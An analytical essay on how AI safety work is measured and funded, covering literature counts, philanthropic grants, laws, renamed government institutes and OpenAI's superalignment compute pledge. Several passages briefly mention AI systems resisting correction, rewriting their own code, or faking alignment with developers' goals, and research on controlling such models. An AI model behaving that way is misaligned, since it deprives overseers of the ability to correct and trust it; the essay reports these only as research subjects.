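For their 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched the scholarly databases Web of Science and Scopus on November 1, 2023. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and they added 117 more by following references from 11 influential papers. They kept the 383 that cited a need for safe AI as part of their motivation and had lessons beyond one narrow application.

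They sorted these papers into eight types of risk, listed here from most to least common:

- Noise and outliers: a system fails on messy or unusual data.
- Lack of monitoring: people can't tell what a system is doing or why.
- System misspecification: designers misunderstand what a system needs to do, or choose an unsuitable model.
- Lack of control enforcement: a system pursues goals its designers didn't intend.
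- Unsafe exploration: a system tries something dangerous while learning.
- Adversarial attacks: someone tampers with the inputs or the training data.
- Non-stationary distributions: conditions change after training.
- Undesirable behavior: a system resists correction, for example, or rewrites its own code.

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest category.

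Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the safety engineering that people already do for aircraft and nuclear plants. They argue that defining the field by existential risk may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, gives the public a false idea of the field, and can turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general. They still want research on existential risk, and they expect a more inclusive field to attract more support and funding.

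These arguments are reasonable, but part of the evidence for them results from the search terms. Statisticians call a method robust if a few bad data points don't throw off its results, so a search for "robust" was bound to find many papers on noisy data, and noise and outliers did come first. One cluster in the review's map of terms consists largely of older methods for sorting data into categories, such as support vector machines and random forests, which few people on either side of the dispute worry about.

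The search also missed people on both sides of the dispute. It didn't look for "fair", "bias" or "discrimination", so it covered engineering more broadly than the ethics community. It also left out web forums and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophic risk first appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this second gap and call their findings a snapshot of peer-reviewed research.

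Their review refutes the idea that everyone who works on safe AI is motivated by fear of extinction. It is less useful against someone who defines AI safety narrowly, because that person can reply that they never meant to include a paper on mislabeled training images.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 follow-up shows how much the results depend on the sources searched. They added 1,397 papers from 35 laboratories and other sources, including individual researchers. In the enlarged collection, system misspecification replaced noise and outliers as the most common risk, and newer worries appeared, such as models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. The new papers also extended the collection to July 2025, so later publication dates may explain part of the change. For ethics, they included everything AIES and FAccT had published since 2018. The totals were 1,780 safety papers and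 1,770 ethics papers, but the near-tie has no significance, because searching more laboratories' websites would have increased safety's lead.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to measure how similar the titles and abstracts were in meaning, and found that the two sets of papers had become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers had moved toward the average ethics paper. Both fields now study misleading benchmarks, the lack of suitable governance and the misuse of models. They still differ in some ways. For example, ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in its design, which safety researchers almost never do. Some of the convergence may be superficial, since many researchers now write with the help of AI, which may make their abstracts sound more alike.

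### A count of 45,000

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, as work on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal harmful side effects. This covers robustness, explainability, alignment and bias. ETO includes bias because it assumes that people who build a credit-scoring system don't intend it to discriminate illegally, so such discrimination is a malfunction.

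The definition is still narrower than the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose. It normally leaves out arguments about what fairness is, most work on privacy and much public policy research. It also leaves out research agendas such as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Work on indirect effects doesn't count either. ETO's example is an article on how AI might eventually destabilize some kinds of government, which sounds a lot like Kasirzadeh's account of how smaller harms could add up to a collapse.

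ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Annual output grew by 312% over that period. ETO's staff labeled a sample of articles by hand, then used it to build a program that classified the rest. A narrower definition of safety would have produced a lower count. In 2024, Semafor presented an earlier edition of the study as evidence of how little safety research there was.

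| Count | Where the papers came from | How papers qualified | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Keywords, then a language model | 2,874, plus 609 mixed |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Two databases and followed-up references, to November 2023 | Three search terms, then human review | 383 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | The 383, plus laboratories and individual researchers, to July 2025 | Source, then human review | 1,780 |
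| ETO | A very large collection of scholarly articles, 2018–2023 | A program trained to apply a broad definition | About 45,000 |

The choice of definition also affects which companies look like leaders in safety. ETO's ranking of companies for 2019 to 2024 has Microsoft near the top with 326 articles, followed by IBM with 241 and Amazon with 194. Robert Bosch, the German car-parts maker, is in the top ten with 93, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Bosch's position makes sense if safety includes making cars brake for pedestrians, but the ranking is a poor guide to which companies work hardest on preventing a catastrophe.

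Part of the explanation is that some companies publish much of their research on their own websites, where databases miss it. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to get around this by classifying the titles of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind put online. But DeepMind's list is an index of papers, while the other two are lists of website posts, which each company chooses to feature. The analysis therefore recommends discounting the difference between DeepMind and the other two.

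### The papers nobody wrote

None of these totals can test the diversion charge. If a doctoral student who would have studied bias in hiring software takes a fellowship to study deceptive models instead, the counts include her papers on deception but can't show the hiring papers she would have written. Roytburg and Miller's near-tie between safety and ethics could have occurred whether thousands of students made this switch or none did.

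Growth doesn't settle the matter either. The combined number of safety and ethics papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, but ethics might have grown faster if safety hadn't been so fashionable. It would be more informative to follow individuals. The collection includes 2,328 authors who have at least two papers and have worked on both safety and ethics, and someone could check whether they moved from bias to safety more often after the open letters of 2023 than before. Even if they did, newcomers might have taken up the work they left.

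The closest thing to evidence of a shift concerns companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classifies 1,178 of these as research on "safety and reliability". A 2026 journal version by Strauss and colleagues calls the same 1,178 papers "AI risk and reliability" research. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to bias. By the end of the period, according to Strauss and colleagues, only academics were still giving ethics and bias any attention.

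The diversion charge predicts this pattern, and a summary of the working paper by Strauss and colleagues lists "existential risk concerns" among the causes, along with commercial pressures. The full 2025 text puts much more weight on the commercial pressures. Companies have little reason to publish research that makes their products look bad, and Strauss and colleagues point out that companies increasingly keep findings to themselves. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with risks such as misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial uses, or copyright. The share was not much higher for universities, at 6%, even though they don't have products to protect. But universities lack the companies' data on how people use the products.

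Fear of extinction also does little to explain the growth in alignment research, because Strauss and colleagues use "alignment" for the training that turns a raw model into a usable product, which a company needs whatever it thinks about superintelligence. The category could contain some of the missing work on bias. If a company trains its chatbot to avoid racial stereotypes and calls this alignment, the count may show a decline in bias research although nobody has stopped doing it.

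## Grants, laws and government institutes

Counts of papers can't show whether work on present harms lost money or political support. Grants and laws come closer, because they record what somebody agreed to pay for or forbid. Erich Grunewald went through such records in 2023, in the review that Swoboda and colleagues rely on, and found that almost nobody on either side of the dispute had checked them. (Grunewald works in AI governance and discloses being closer to the people who worry about catastrophe.)

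### Grunewald's five strands

The review covers policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and a comparison with environmentalism.

Grunewald's best policy example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. That coverage suggests that fear of extinction had not crowded out concern about present harms. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that same month that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The bills show some interest, but introducing a bill takes little effort, and Grunewald conceded that Congress wasn't passing any.

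Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. This also set back people who worried about catastrophe, because the order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth had to cover all of democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organizers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Grunewald accepted the summit as some evidence of crowding out but discounted it, arguing that global meetings naturally take up global problems. Swoboda and colleagues later repeated this argument. It holds for some present harms, such as a biased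 local hiring system, but is weaker for deepfakes, which easily cross borders.

Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onward to estimate whether interest in existential risk raised or lowered interest in 14 other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. The table shows six of them. All figures are in standard deviations, which measure how much a topic's popularity usually varies. Each effect is the change in a topic's popularity when interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation. An effect of 0.3 is fairly small and would lift a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile.

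| Search topic | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Overall change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

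The interval excludes zero for only four of the 14 topics. Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League went up, while copyright and AI ethics went down. Grunewald names copyright as the one possible exception to the good news and points out that the word covers far more than AI. Grunewald should also have mentioned the small fall for "AI ethics".

The only clear rises are for a critic and an advocacy group, while both clear falls are for subjects. Reporters who wrote about extinction in 2023 often wanted to quote someone who disagreed, so readers may have looked up Bender without becoming more interested in the harms she writes about. The estimate for algorithmic bias counts against this explanation, though its interval just includes zero.

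Grunewald calls all of this weak evidence, because the method assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of searches. The method also gives the odd result that interest in existential risk seems to have raised searches for Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark but slightly lowered them for Paul Christiano. Overall interest rose for 11 of the 14 topics after the spring of 2023, but searches for nearly everything to do with AI rose that year. Trippenbach and colleagues' later search data suggest that extinction never became a popular search.

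The Twitter figures have a similar weakness, because a public quarrel can bring followers to everyone in it. People who focus on present harms gained followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan saw sudden jumps. The figures would also be hard to update, since many academics have left the site.

In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On November 1, 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a deadline.

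Grunewald's table of grants covers only two foundations and three recipients. Foundations can also take months to approve a grant, so events that spring may have had little influence on the August 2023 decisions. Grunewald claims only that the figures make the worst and most immediate outcomes implausible, which seems about right.

A common retort is that nobody accuses environmentalists who worry about climate tipping points of distracting from the loss of bird habitats. Grunewald found this comparison unconvincing. Hardly any environmentalists care only about current harms, and the few who do complain that climate change gets all the attention. Perhaps more of them should complain, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. But Santosh Harish, who knows the subject well, told an interviewer that rich countries took up climate change after getting air pollution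 under control, and that poor countries never forgot about air pollution. Whether one cause distracts from another depends on the details, so the comparison doesn't help either side much.

Grunewald concluded that the question wasn't very important, because people would stop arguing about distraction if they agreed on how big the risks were. This is probably true of much of the dispute. But two people who both put the chance of extinction at 5% could still disagree about whether an open letter about extinction helps or hurts someone who has been wrongfully arrested. Records could help settle that factual disagreement.

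### Whose money it is

Spending on catastrophic risk has grown greatly since Grunewald wrote. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

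Coefficient says this money goes to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means bringing people and organizations into the field. The grants it highlights are mostly narrow. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research. Redwood Research, which studies models that fake good behavior and ways to keep them under control, got more than $70 million over two years. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. Coefficient approved that grant 12 days after first discussing it with him. The exception is Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress in general and got $68 million over three years. None of these grants is for work on bias or deepfakes, but Coefficient chose these examples from the hundreds of grants it makes.

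The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who want to raise or give money, lists ten other funders. Its rough figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, and the 2025 total includes $400 million for Coefficient, more than Coefficient reports. The 2026 figures are partly guesswork. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, the *Bulletin* doubled the amount that seems to have been paid out in the first half of the year.

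The nearest equivalent for present harms is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar. The coalition has promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Coefficient alone expects to spend about ten times that yearly average in 2026.

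Even that ratio overstates the funding for research on present harms, because Humanity AI also pays for many other things across its five areas of democracy, education, culture, work and security. According to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the first $8 million from the coalition's pooled fund goes to 12 organizations. DAIR and the AI Now Institute, a group that studies the power of AI companies, get $500,000 each. But it would be a stretch to count two of the other grants in the announcement as research on present harms. Kinfolk Tech gets $500,000 to explore how people remember through art and technology, and $3 million goes to a project that will bring communities together in libraries to discuss how they can influence AI.

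The remaining $10 million is for an open call that Humanity AI (2026) launched in September for community-led projects in education, work and culture. Democracy and security aren't among the listed areas. The coalition puts automated lending decisions under "security", so a group that audits lending software for bias might struggle to qualify.

The two kinds of funding mostly come from different sources. None of the ten foundations in Humanity AI is among the *Bulletin*'s safety funders. Coefficient gets most of its money from Tuna and Moskovitz, and if it stopped funding AI work, that money would most likely go to its other causes, which include global health, farm animals and protection against pandemics. Coefficient reports that it is also increasing its spending on all of these in 2026.

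The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, funds work on both catastrophic risks and present harms. The *Bulletin* estimates that it will give $250 million in 2026 through its program on "AI resilience", up from nothing in 2025. This program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of models, but also AI's effects on young people, so a total for "safety funders" already includes some work on present harms. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, the same amount as the year before. On these figures, the community fund's share of the two programs' combined spending has fallen from all of it to about a sixth, though its budget hasn't changed. But the fund mostly helps charities, arts groups and local newspapers explore what AI could do for them, so its share is a poor measure of support for research on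 harm.

Diversion could still happen even though the donors are separate, for one thing because some donors haven't chosen yet. Coefficient is planning for a possible wave of new philanthropic money, and if the new donors hear mainly about extinction, present-harm groups may never get to make their case.

The other involves competition for staff. Coefficient encourages the groups it supports to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talent, and reports that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. A group with $500,000 can't outbid one with $160 million, and neither grant totals nor counts of papers would show researchers leaving an ethics group for better pay.

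Public funding has a different problem because a government's programs share a budget. In May 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic" AI safety, meaning how AI affects society and the systems people depend on. Its announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, gives deepfakes and cyberattacks as examples. The UK AI Safety Institute, which ran the program, defined AI safety broadly in *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* as protecting society from "present and future harms".

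The same institute's later program, the Alignment Project, is three times as large and narrower. The UK government reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* in February 2026 that the project would have £27 million, with its first grants going to 60 projects in eight countries. Its definition could include present harms. The UK AI Security Institute wants powerful systems to act as people intend, without harmful behavior, and a chatbot that insults a customer's religion fails that test. But the institute also warns of future systems that people can't understand or control, so applicants can guess that it is looking for research on those systems.

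This looks more like diversion than anything in the philanthropic figures, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, and Microsoft and others also contributed, so British taxpayers provided only part of the money. Some of the outside money would probably not have gone to a program on deepfakes.

### Laws on fakes and laws on disasters

In 2024, when catastrophic risk from AI was being widely discussed, Governor Newsom signed California's bills on deepfakes, a present harm, and vetoed its bill on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues report that he worried the vetoed bill would burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation. He also objected that smaller, specialized models might prove just as disruptive as large ones. The first concern is a reason to reject almost any rule that costs AI companies money, including one on bias.

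In the fall of 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks and a law on present harms within about two weeks, which suggests that the legislature had room for both. Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Senate Bill 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

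Senate Bill 53, the catastrophic-risk law that passed, was much milder than the bill Newsom had vetoed, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Rules on catastrophic risk became law once they required less of developers. Rules on present harms don't seem to have been the obstacle, and nothing suggests that the chatbot law was weakened because the legislature was considering Senate Bill 53 at the same time.

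The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures out of ordinary photographs, has applied since December 2, 2026. Sexual deepfakes are a clear present harm, and the ban came more than three years after the extinction statement. The EU introduced it through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to its AI Act. But the same amendment postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness, to December 2027 and August 2028.

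One present harm got a new ban, while the rules for others were delayed. People waiting for those rules lost something, but the delay benefited companies that wanted more time to comply and lighter paperwork, and did not help efforts to reduce catastrophic risk.

A critic could fairly object that deepfakes are the easy case, since almost nobody will defend fake nudes of schoolgirls in a legislature. Discrimination is harder to address because companies deny it, experts disagree about how to measure it, and stopping it costs money. California's deepfake bills and the European ban show that politicians can still act on present harms, but neither helps a woman whose job application a machine turned down. The record on bias since 2023 is bad, consisting of one revoked American order and one postponed set of European duties. However, industry pressure and a change of president explain both setbacks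 well enough without the diversion charge.

### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) listed the risks the institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", he wrote, because his department was dealing with those elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, but did not say how much it spends.

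Kyle also insisted that little had changed. In his statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he described the new name as a better fit for "the priorities they have always focussed on". He was partly right. The institute grew out of the government's preparations for the 2023 summit, and according to its 2024 call for grant proposals, it had so far concentrated on how people could misuse models and how models might cause harm by accident. But in the same call the institute also promised to look at present harms, and the £8.5 million on offer suggests that the promise was deliberate.

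Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, criticized the change in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He said that the government had previously committed to tackling a range of harms through the government's AI institute, and that it was unclear whether any plan to address them remained. Kyle's reply that another program handles bias answers this complaint about scope only if that program has comparable staff and access to companies' models. Unlike the government institute, a grant competition usually can't test a new model in cooperation with its developer.

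AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which was announced as AI companies were bringing their models into national security work. AI Now argued that such models have security weaknesses, so using them for defense could make a country less safe. If that is right, a remit built around national security may leave out the risk of using these models for defense.

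The line Kyle drew doesn't match the one between present harms and catastrophic risk. The UK government announced a new team on criminal misuse, which would look for ways to stop people from using AI to make sexual images of children. That harm and biased lending are both happening now, but the institute leaves biased lending to others. It seems to take on a present harm only when somebody commits a crime. Kyle also kept the subject that most worries people who fear catastrophe. Citing an international report led by Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and the Alignment Project has since funded work on that concern.

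The American institute changed its name less than four months later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated June 3, announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and described the center as "pro-innovation, pro-science". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he wanted the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for foreign influence in rival countries' AI, and resist what he considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

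People disagreed about how much this changed. FedScoop judged that the center's main role was more or less the same, since it would still test models and deal with the industry for the government. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. Both can be right, because a laboratory can run the same tests for a different purpose, and the purpose affects which results people act on.

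In September 2025, one of the center's first big evaluations under its new name compared the abilities and security of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with those of American models. It also counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading narratives favored by the Chinese Communist Party. The government had just condemned censorship but was still checking what chatbots said about politics, and it now worried about different kinds of speech.

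### Who narrowed the remits

Critics could read the British change as proof of the diversion charge: people who worried about catastrophe helped to set up the institute, its agenda followed their concerns, and a minister then removed bias from that agenda. The first two claims are fair, as Krueger's role there and the program of the 2023 summit suggest. Narrow definitions probably also made Kyle's decision easier. The institute had little work on bias to close, whereas it would have had to close a large team in public.

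But the third step looks political. Kyle grouped bias with freedom of speech, and hardly anyone in the safety community had asked for a promise about free speech. The pairing makes more sense as a response to American conservatives, who regard efforts against bias and misinformation as censorship. JD Vance, the US vice president, attacked European governments over free speech at the same conference on the same day. This evidence is circumstantial, and Kyle said the new name matched what the public expected. Still, people worried about extinction had been making the same arguments for years, so concern about Washington's reaction explains the timing better than their campaign does.

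In the United States, the political explanation is much stronger. Lutnick said openly what he disliked. His list of "demonstrable" risks includes biological and chemical weapons but not loss of control, the risk that skeptics consider least demonstrable. If researchers focused on catastrophic risks had been behind the change, they would hardly have left out their central concern.

Events in April 2026 make that explanation even harder to believe. The center got a new director, Collin Burns, who lasted less than a week. According to anonymous Washington Post sources cited in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), officials pushed Burns out over his past work at Anthropic, with which the administration was fighting. If this second-hand account is accurate, Burns lost the job because of his ties to the company most closely associated with fear of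 AI catastrophe.

The names of the international summits have followed a similar course. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in 2023. South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit the next year, France the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. If talk of extinction did dominate the series at first, it stopped shaping the title within months. Researchers on bias didn't become the main influence either, and the words "action" and "impact" also suit ministers who want to promote new data centers.

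The US government's center for AI safety gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British body, the UK AI Security Institute, now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of the British government. The American one has been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will politicize its findings, while others hope it will bring the center more money. As of November 2026 it had no permanent director, and it had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can no longer tell which harms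 it studies.

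## What developers have counted as safety work

Now that the American center has stopped publishing its research, outsiders depend even more on what AI companies report about themselves. Critics who say developers claim too much credit for safety expect those reports to mislead, because a company can add content moderation to its work on catastrophic risk and call the total "safety". The best-documented test of this expectation is a promise OpenAI made in 2023 and described differently a year later.

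### A fifth of the computing power

On July 5, 2023, about five weeks after its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the extinction statement, OpenAI announced a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), warned that such a system could lead to human extinction and admitted that nobody knew how to control one. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. (Compute is computing power, which for AI mostly means time on specialized chips.)

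The plan needed a lot of compute. The team wanted to build an automated researcher, roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on a vast scale to align more powerful systems. Because people can't reliably check the work of a machine much smarter than they are, other AI systems would help judge its answers during training. The team would then search the trained model automatically for bad behavior and signs of trouble in its inner workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

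OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, disinformation, bias and addiction. The company was already using "safety" broadly but had promised the compute to one narrow part of that work. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from later that month, Leike likewise said that the 20% would go "to this effort", which he hoped would succeed by mid-2027.

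The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team had never received close to a fifth of the compute. Half a dozen people familiar with its work said that it got far less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for more chips.

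Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to requests for comment. But Leike had written publicly a few days earlier that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", though he gave no figures. Most of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023, while one said it had been there from the beginning.

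### "Across the entire company"

In a U.S. Senate (2024) letter dated July 22, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor its 20% commitment and, if not, what percentage it was spending. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later. NDTV (2024) reported that Kwon promised to keep the commitment, and that Altman then elaborated on social media. The wording had changed at each step:

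| Date | Who | Twenty percent of what? | For what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 5, 2023 | OpenAI's announcement | "the compute we've secured to date" | "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" |
| July 22, 2024 | The five senators | "its computing resources" | "research on AI safety" |
| July 31, 2024 | Kwon, in reply | computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | "safety efforts happening across our company" |
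| August 1, 2024 | Altman, on X | "the computing resources" | "safety efforts across the entire company" |

The senators made this easier for OpenAI by asking about "AI safety" in general, although their letter cited the 2023 announcement in a footnote. OpenAI answered the question they asked, but Kwon went further and wrote that the commitment "was always intended" to apply across the company.

That is partly right. In the announcement, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. Compute that another team used to work on aligning superintelligence would have counted toward the promise from the start, so a shortfall in one team's budget doesn't by itself show that OpenAI broke it.

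But which team does the work is a separate question from what the work is for. OpenAI had listed disinformation among the things it was already working on, so readers of the 2023 announcement would not have guessed that a project to stop ChatGPT from writing disinformation could count toward the 20%. Under the wider reading, such projects can count, and OpenAI might then have to do very little new work.

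Some of the training that makes ChatGPT better behaved might count too. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that such methods would not scale to superintelligence, because they depend on people being able to supervise the model. So the wider reading could include techniques that the new team was supposed to replace.

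OpenAI could reply that researchers learn to control future systems by working on real ones. It did say in the 2023 announcement that existing models could help it study many of the problems. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company needed rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", and they put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about controlling later ones. This view is respectable, and many safety researchers share some version of it. It would have justified changing the pledge openly, but it doesn't justify Altman's claim that OpenAI had described the pledge this way "last july".

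### What remains unknown about the pledge

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any account of how it has used the computing power. An outsider would need to know how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, how much of that it has since used for safety, and which projects it counts as safety work.

The schedule is also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the total in the fourth year. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise by providing most of the total late in the period.

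By then, keeping the pledge might take only a small share of OpenAI's compute. The pledge was for a share of the compute OpenAI had secured in 2023, and AI companies have bought enormous amounts since. If, hypothetically, a company's computing power tripled every year, a fifth of its 2023 capacity would be less than 1% of its capacity in 2026. A reader who remembers only "20% for safety" will imagine something much larger, and Altman's version makes that misreading more likely because it left out "secured".

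The episode supports part of the charge about credit. When legislators asked about a promise on superintelligence, OpenAI's leaders gave a total for all safety work, which the broad meaning of "safety" allowed them to do. But the episode doesn't show that content moderation took the alignment team's chips. Leike blamed products, and the chips could have gone to training new models or serving paying customers. There is also no sign that the answer improved the senators' opinion of the company.

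### A hundred units of spending

A hypothetical company spends 100 units in a year. It spends 2 on alignment, 3 on testing whether its models could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, 15 on content moderation and other protection for users, and 80 on everything else. The company could correctly report that safety is 5% of its spending, counting only the first two items, or 20%, counting user protection as well.

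This company would already meet a pledge to spend 20% on safety, but to meet a pledge to spend 20% on alignment, it would have to spend ten times as much on alignment as it does now. OpenAI's real figures may be very different, but the two readings of its pledge could differ in the same way.

Now suppose the company changes its priorities the following year while its total budget stays at 100:

| | Alignment | Tests for catastrophic misuse | Moderation and user protection | Narrow total | Broad total |
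|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 2 | 3 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| It cuts moderation | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| It moves money from alignment to moderation | 1 | 3 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| It moves money from alignment to tests | 1 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 20 |

If the company publishes only a narrow total, an investor or legislator reading the safety report can't see that it has cut moderation by more than half, though a teenager whose classmates are making fake nude pictures of her might notice. If it publishes only a broad total, it can halve its alignment work and report no change, which is what people who make the credit charge worry about.

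In the last row, neither total changes, but alignment has lost half its budget to another kind of work on catastrophic risk. A narrow definition therefore doesn't solve the problem for alignment researchers either. Tests for catastrophic misuse, such as whether a model can help to make a pathogen, are valuable, but they don't show whether the model would pursue goals of its own.

Companies can also choose which total to divide by. Suppose 60 of the 100 units pay for running the company's products and 40 for research and development (R&D). If all the narrow safety work is research, the same 5 units are 5% of total spending but 12.5% of R&D spending. Safety's share of spending can also differ a lot from its share of staff or compute, since a team of well-paid theorists may use very little compute.

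### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives figures on how much of the company's research AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and where its compute goes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of the compute Anthropic spent on AI research and development from July 13 to July 20, while research done by AI used about 12%.

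This 6% is not readily comparable to OpenAI's 20%, because the two figures differ in almost every respect. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by a certain date, to be used over four years, while Anthropic estimated a share of its research compute over about a week. A big training run that week would have lowered Anthropic's percentage even if its safety researchers had carried on as before.

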